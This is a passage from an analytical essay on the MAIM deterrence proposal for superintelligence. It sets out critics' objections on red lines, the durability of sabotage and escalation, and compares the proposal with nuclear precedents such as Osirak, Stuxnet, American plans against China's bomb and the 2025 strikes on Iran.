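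A rule against particular abilities has problems too. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers can improve a model considerably after its main training. Even developers can't reliably predict how good a model will become at a particular task.

Critics and defenders also disagree about how much time there would be to act. Hendrycks and Khoja cite David Abecassis's objection that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. They answer that most projections give months or years, which would be plenty of time, and that inspections would in any case make it possible to draw lines earlier.

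They don't think a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how devastating the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft entering NATO airspace. Nobody has defined exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

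These examples show that vague threats can deter, but they involve dangers that a government can misjudge and survive. If NATO tolerates one aircraft too many, it can shoot down the next. A government that waited too long during an intelligence recursion might not get another chance, so it would be tempted to act early, when the evidence was weakest.

### Whether the damage would last

Many of the critics think sabotage would only slow a project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a country can rebuild datacentres and move its training elsewhere. MIRI adds that developers watch training closely and can restore an earlier copy of a model if something goes wrong. It also has some evidence from two crisis exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed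 both countries but stopped neither. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in an exercise don't risk a real war.

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it no reason not to try.

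Suppose the United States values superintelligence at 100 and stopping voluntarily at 50. The table shows how high it would have to estimate the chance of successful sabotage before it preferred to stop.

| Score if sabotage succeeds | What this might mean | The United States stops if the chance of successful sabotage is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | It loses only the project, as it would have by stopping | Never, unless sabotage is certain to succeed |
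| 40 | It also loses expensive datacentres | 83% |
| 0 | The attack leads to a terrible war | 50% |

These scores are also invented, but they illustrate how deterrence can fail even when the threat is real. If the United States expected to score 40 and thought sabotage had an 80% chance of succeeding, it would go ahead. China would then have good reason to attack, and both countries would end up in the conflict the threat was supposed to prevent.

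MIRI describes this as the difference between threatening to make a rival's project fail (denial) and threatening to make the rival regret the project even if it succeeds (punishment). If sabotage can't reliably stop the project, a government has to threaten attacks on other targets, which makes the strategy much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. A government determined to build it would have to spend money on protecting its datacentres instead of on research. It might also choose a less risky way of developing AI if a recursion was the step most likely to provoke sabotage. They don't believe a state would carry on whatever the consequences if it expected other countries to keep escalating.

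The critics may also underestimate what a short delay can do. If China is about eight months behind and keeps working, an attack that delays the United States by eight months would remove the whole lead. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay wrote that stealing a model's weights is arguably also a way of sabotaging the leader's project, because it narrows the gap.

But a delay does much less to reduce the danger of losing control. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, China gains little from delaying it by eight months unless somebody uses the time to make it safer. China could even make matters worse by catching up, since the United States would have no lead left to use for safety work.

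### How a crisis could escalate

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr returns to the criticisms he made with Rehman and Mueller. They don't think the threat of sabotage is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Each side would also watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war, in what they call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". And a country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it.

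Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States could deter the sabotage itself. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Suppose an American threat raised the chance of war in the first row of the decision table from 20% to 50%. China's expected loss from sabotage would rise from 37 to 67, more than the 60 it would lose by waiting, so it would no longer attack even a clear and vulnerable bid for dominance.

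This also weakens the power grid example. If vague American threats have protected the grid from cyberattacks, similar threats could protect American datacentres, in which case MAIM would not restrain the United States.

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja deny that sabotage is the aggressive act and reply that the phrase better describes a bid for total dominance. They expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand what superintelligence could do. They also think the critics blame MAIM for risks that come from racing.

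That is a fair reply to the objection that states may attack each other, since they might do so even if nobody had written about MAIM. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to prepare for sabotage and announce when they would use it. Preparation could make an attack easier to order, and a public threat could make backing down embarrassing for a leader. Whether clearer threats would prevent more wars than they started is a matter of judgement.

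Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

His figures also imply a 17% chance that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That could mean anything from rebuilding the datacentres to a world war. Sabotage that causes a serious delay would lead to American restraint in three cases out of five. The estimate may leave out the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues want most, in which the threat alone leads to restraint and nobody attacks.

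### Revisions and alternatives

Hendrycks and Khoja made the proposal less dependent on its comparison with MAD, which they call a teaching aid. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, so they don't think it matters whether a country could retaliate or prove who had attacked it. Strategists often reserve "pre-emption" for striking an enemy that is about to attack. Sabotaging an unfinished project is closer to a preventive attack, which is harder to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja also now present MAIM as a temporary measure, meant to last some years until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

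MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Inspectors could see these more easily, and governments would have more time to respond. But governments would also have to give up or delay some useful AI, and threaten each other over chip factories and datacentres that don't yet endanger anyone.

Mazarr prefers a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would improve its intelligence, keep up in AI, and make its datacentres and the rest of society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces one decisive moment, but he concedes that things could change if one did arrive. Frelinger and Mueller's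 plan for a resilient AI industry has a similar aim.

Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree most sharply about protecting datacentres. Mazarr thinks a country that can survive an attack has less to fear and is less likely to panic. Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and they would treat a rival's insistence on it as evidence of bad intentions. Both could be right, because the same defences would protect a cautious project and a reckless one. To tell the two apart, a rival would have to know what was going on inside the project, which is the problem Arnold describes.

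The same problem affects computer security. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the strongest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into American projects and disrupt them without missiles. But a laboratory open to Chinese spies may also be open to criminals and terrorists, whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep away from dangerous AI.

Most of this debate is about the United States and China, but the logic applies to any country that fears being left behind. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

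Involving more countries would make a bid for dominance harder to complete, but it would also make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose five governments were watching the same project and acting independently. If each had a 30% chance of detecting and stopping a real bid, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 83%. If each also had a 10% chance of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 41%. An agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't remove that risk, because Moscow could be just as afraid of a superintelligence the two shared.

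## The nuclear precedents behind the sabotage proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues use five episodes from nuclear history to support deterrence by sabotage: mutual assured destruction, the 1972 treaty on missile defences, Bertrand Russell's threats against the Soviet Union, American plans to cripple China's nuclear programme, and the Stuxnet computer worm. Only Stuxnet was an actual attack on a nuclear programme. Governments have carried out several other such attacks, mostly by bombing, and these are a better guide to what sabotage might achieve than the stand-off between the superpowers.

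### From the first bombs to mutual destruction

A diagram in *Superintelligence Strategy* has arrows from the first American bombs to the first Soviet ones and then to mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues mark that outcome as stable, and they mark both a first strike by either country and disarmament by both as unstable. Matching arrows lead from American and Chinese work on powerful AI to mutual assured AI malfunction.

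Mutual assured destruction took about fifteen years to develop after the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but it couldn't count on destroying the United States after an American first strike until the 1960s. The intervening years included the Korean War, another crisis over Berlin and the Cuban missile crisis, which Hendrycks and colleagues themselves use to show how close the world came to nuclear war.

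The diagram also omits what the two countries did between 1945 and 1949. The Soviet Union, as the weaker power, spied on the United States and raced to catch up. The United States considered preventive war but decided against it, and neither country sabotaged the other's bomb programme.

The closest nuclear equivalent to MAIM would have been a Soviet attack on Los Alamos or Hanford before the Trinity test. After that the United States had its bomb, and sabotage could only have slowed production. Soviet intelligence did have people inside Los Alamos at the time, but the two countries were allies against Germany, and a spy who damaged the laboratory would probably have lost access to it. Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, so the design was worth more to him than an American delay. (Hanford did lose power once to enemy action. In March 1945 a Japanese balloon bomb drifted across the Pacific and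 hit a power line, but the Japanese had no idea what was there.)

A Chinese government with a spy in an American AI laboratory would have a similar choice. As long as it thought it could catch up, it might well prefer to copy the model weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues also write that mutual assured destruction "once restrained the nuclear arms race", but it's hard to see this in the size of the stockpiles. The American stockpile grew from about 170 bombs in 1949 to about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet one later grew larger still. Fear of retaliation may have kept leaders from using nuclear weapons, but they went on building them, and building is what Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop with AI.

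### The treaty against missile defences

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which originally allowed each country two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles per site. A country that could shoot down most of the enemy missiles that survived its own first strike might be tempted to strike, so both countries agreed to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify large datacentres.

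The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree to leave themselves open to attack. But by 1972 each superpower could already destroy the other, and neither had an effective defence, so they gave up little. Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM can bring stability "without lengthy treaty negotiations", yet the treaty they use as an example took two and a half years to negotiate.

A ban on fortified datacentres would also be harder to define than one on missile defences. Missile defences needed huge radars, which satellites could photograph years before the radars worked. A datacentre's owner has ordinary reasons to protect it from fire, criminals and spies, and many of the same measures would help against a foreign saboteur.

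The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over each other to check for military preparations. The United States left that treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

### What Bertrand Russell proposed

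Hendrycks and colleagues write that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union "to thwart its rise". Their source, Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), describes a less extreme proposal, in which the West would threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy or joined a world government.

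Perkins thinks it matters a great deal whether Russell expected the threat to work. Russell did expect it to work from 1945 to 1947, and in a 1947 speech he called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. In September 1945 he told a friend that he would not dream of advocating an American war on Russia.

Russell became less hopeful in 1948, after the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan. In March he wrote that he had no opinion on whether the Soviets would comply. In May he wrote in a private letter, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", but he still supported the threat. Perkins considers this the harshest position Russell ever took. Russell later said he had forgotten the letter until its recipient published it in 1954.

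Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, agrees that Russell made a conditional threat to prevent a war. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, still thinks that Russell called for preventive war. He had argued earlier that the condition hardly mattered, because Russell was demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Russell sometimes accepted the harsher description himself. The Spectator (1996) quotes a 1959 BBC interview in which he was asked whether he had advocated a preventive war against communism. "It's entirely true," he said, "and I don't repent of it."

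On Perkins's reading, Russell wanted to use the monopoly to get an agreement, which makes him a better precedent for Aschenbrenner's plan than for MAIM. His case shows that a thoughtful person could find such a war acceptable, but he held no government office, and the United States government had to decide whether to fight one.

### Why the United States didn't attack

General Groves came closer than Russell to the logic of MAIM. He wrote in January 1946 that if Americans were realistic, they would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The military historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 and influenced military planning. But leaders were often cryptic about it, because Americans had a strong ideal of never striking first.

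There were also practical objections to an attack. The United States was short of bombs and the Soviet army was strong, which weakened American threats in negotiation and would have made an attack very risky. American planners also didn't know where the important Soviet nuclear sites were, because they had no satellites and the Soviets kept the sites off maps.

The Americans also thought they had plenty of time. An official who believed the CIA's forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb had little reason to risk a war in 1948, and by the time those forecasts proved wrong, the Soviets already had the bomb.

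Some people then argued for attacking before the Soviets had many more atomic bombs. NSC-68, the secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected the idea. It doubted that an American attack would force the Soviet Union to give in, and said the Soviets could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned his speech, and a week later Truman said on the radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

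American datacentres would be easier for China to find than Soviet reactors were for the United States. But Chinese leaders would face similar doubts about whether an attack would succeed and how the United States would respond. If they wrongly believed that superintelligence was years away, they might also wait too long to attack.

### The plans to attack China's programme

The United States came closer to using force in the early 1960s, when China was trying to build its first bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that President Kennedy and his advisers "did much more than talk". One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the decade.

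In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the government a list of options for pressuring China, including sabotage, a naval blockade, air raids on nuclear plants, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General LeMay, the acting chairman, called using overt force "unrealistic" because China might retaliate and might not keep any promise it made under pressure. The chiefs thought joint action with the Soviet Union would work better.

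Kennedy tried to get Soviet help. That July his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the security chief of Taiwan and son of its president, suggested a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly that deep into China without being shot down.

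In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished a study of the main options for attacking China's nuclear sites. He concluded that destroying the sites completely by bombing would take too many flights. A hundred saboteurs from Taiwan could do great damage at one site, but attacking several at about the same time would be difficult. He thought an attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

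Johnson thought using force wasn't worth the risk, because a few Chinese bombs wouldn't change the balance of power. Others wanted to reduce the political effect of a test without using force. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes a 1962 plan to influence world opinion about a Chinese bomb, partly through articles the CIA would place in foreign newspapers without revealing their source.

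On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than make an unprovoked attack alone. Johnson approved the decision the same day. They still hoped for Soviet cooperation, but the Soviet ambassador turned them down ten days later. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

The Americans had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's had, but it used uranium. American analysts also thought a plant at Baotou held a plutonium reactor, when it actually made nuclear fuel materials. Robert Johnson thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou might never be finished, but it had already produced suitable uranium in January. A raid on Baotou alone could therefore have looked successful while leaving Lanzhou, the most important plant, untouched.

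These plans show that a great power will seriously consider attacking a rival's programme. But the United States decided against it in 1964, even though it had nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons and China had none. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that superintelligence would threaten its owner's rivals far more than China's first bombs threatened the United States. If so, China might accept risks that President Johnson wouldn't, but it would also be attacking a much stronger opponent than the one Johnson faced.

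### Retaliation and denial

Under mutual assured destruction, a country can build and keep nuclear weapons but expects terrible punishment if it uses them. Under MAIM, a country expects rivals to wreck its AI project before it has anything to use. Strategists call the first deterrence by retaliation and the second deterrence by denial.

Retaliation can deter even when it is unlikely. Suppose a leader would gain 100 from a nuclear attack that went unanswered and lose 10,000 if the victim struck back. A chance of retaliation of just over 1% would be enough to make the attack a bad idea. Now suppose the leader would gain 100 from superintelligence and lose 10 if saboteurs wrecked the datacentres. Sabotage would then need about a 91% chance of success to put the leader off. (Again, the numbers are only illustrative.)

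Denial also requires the threatened country to act first. It has to sabotage an AI project in peacetime, based on what its spies think the project will become, whereas a government that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened. If the target rebuilds, the country has to sabotage the project again.

MAIM is therefore closer to counterproliferation, the use of force or other active measures to keep a country from getting nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja now rely less on the comparison with mutual assured destruction, so the record of counterproliferation matters more to their case.

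### What Stuxnet did to Iran

Stuxnet is the best precedent for covert cyberattacks on AI. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel made the worm, although neither government has admitted it. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, while showing the operators normal readings. Engineers could easily have mistaken the damage for ordinary breakdowns.

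International inspectors' records suggest that Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. It soon replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials told reporters that the programme had lost 18 months to two years, but the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the Stuxnet worm had done little to slow enrichment. By then Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. It removed about 13,000 of them under the 2015 nuclear agreement, far more than Stuxnet had destroyed, although the United States left the agreement in 2018.

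Hendrycks and colleagues point out that large AI training runs are also unpredictable, which would give a saboteur cover. That cover could help an attack succeed, but a company that blamed the damage on a software bug wouldn't learn that anyone objected to its project. Covert sabotage can deter only once the victim suspects it, and by then the victim can start looking for the saboteur.

Iran probably retaliated once the Stuxnet worm became public. American prosecutors later charged several Iranians with cyberattacks on dozens of American banks between 2011 and 2013, and many analysts saw those attacks as a response to Stuxnet.

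### Raids and air strikes

The earliest attacks on a nuclear programme took place during the Second World War. Germany got heavy water for its reactor research from a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. Norwegian commandos blew up the production equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it working again within months. American bombers hit the plant that November. In February 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany, and 18 people died. These attacks slowed German reactor work, but they probably didn't prevent a German bomb, because the army had decided in 1942 that one wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war.

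On 7 June 1981 Israeli planes destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was at war with Iran and didn't strike back. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in Revisiting Osirak (2011), finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult path to the bomb, but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. By one widely cited account, its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme in 1991. Supporters of the raid reply that Saddam might have found another reason to start a weapons programme, and would then have had a reactor too.

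Israel's attack on Syria was more successful. On 6 September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in the eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel did not acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Assad to avoid retaliating. He denied the reactor had existed and cleared the site. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to replace it. Syria depended on North Korea for the design and soon had a civil war to fight, whereas the United States and China can both rebuild their own datacentres.

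In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists, and American bombers hit the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. It then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026.

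| Attack | Estimated delay | Retaliation | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, 1943–44 | Months | Already at war | Repaired the plant, then tried to move the heavy water |
| Osirak, 1981 | Disputed | None | Started a larger, secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | None | Denied everything and didn't rebuild |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | From very little to two years | Probably cyberattacks on banks | Replaced the centrifuges and added more |
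| Iran, 2025 | From a few months to two years | Missiles at Israel and an American base | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |
| Iran, 2026 | No settled estimate | Missiles at Israel and American bases | Too early to judge |

The attacks on Iraq and Iran cast doubt on an important part of MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade countries to accept inspections. Inspectors had access to Osirak and to Iran's main enrichment plants before the attacks, and both countries hid more of their work afterwards. The best counterexample is Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, although it had also been negotiating for years to end sanctions.

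Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran, the countries targeted, could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so their attackers took a much smaller risk than China would by bombing American datacentres, or the United States would by bombing Chinese ones. Ukraine damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with drones in June 2025 without provoking a nuclear response, but the two countries had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than three years.

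The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after the two countries fought along their border, but it never did. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to such an attack. China had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and had since tested a hydrogen bomb.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, despite several military crises. The agreement resembles the promise that Mazarr wants the United States and China to make about their AI programmes.
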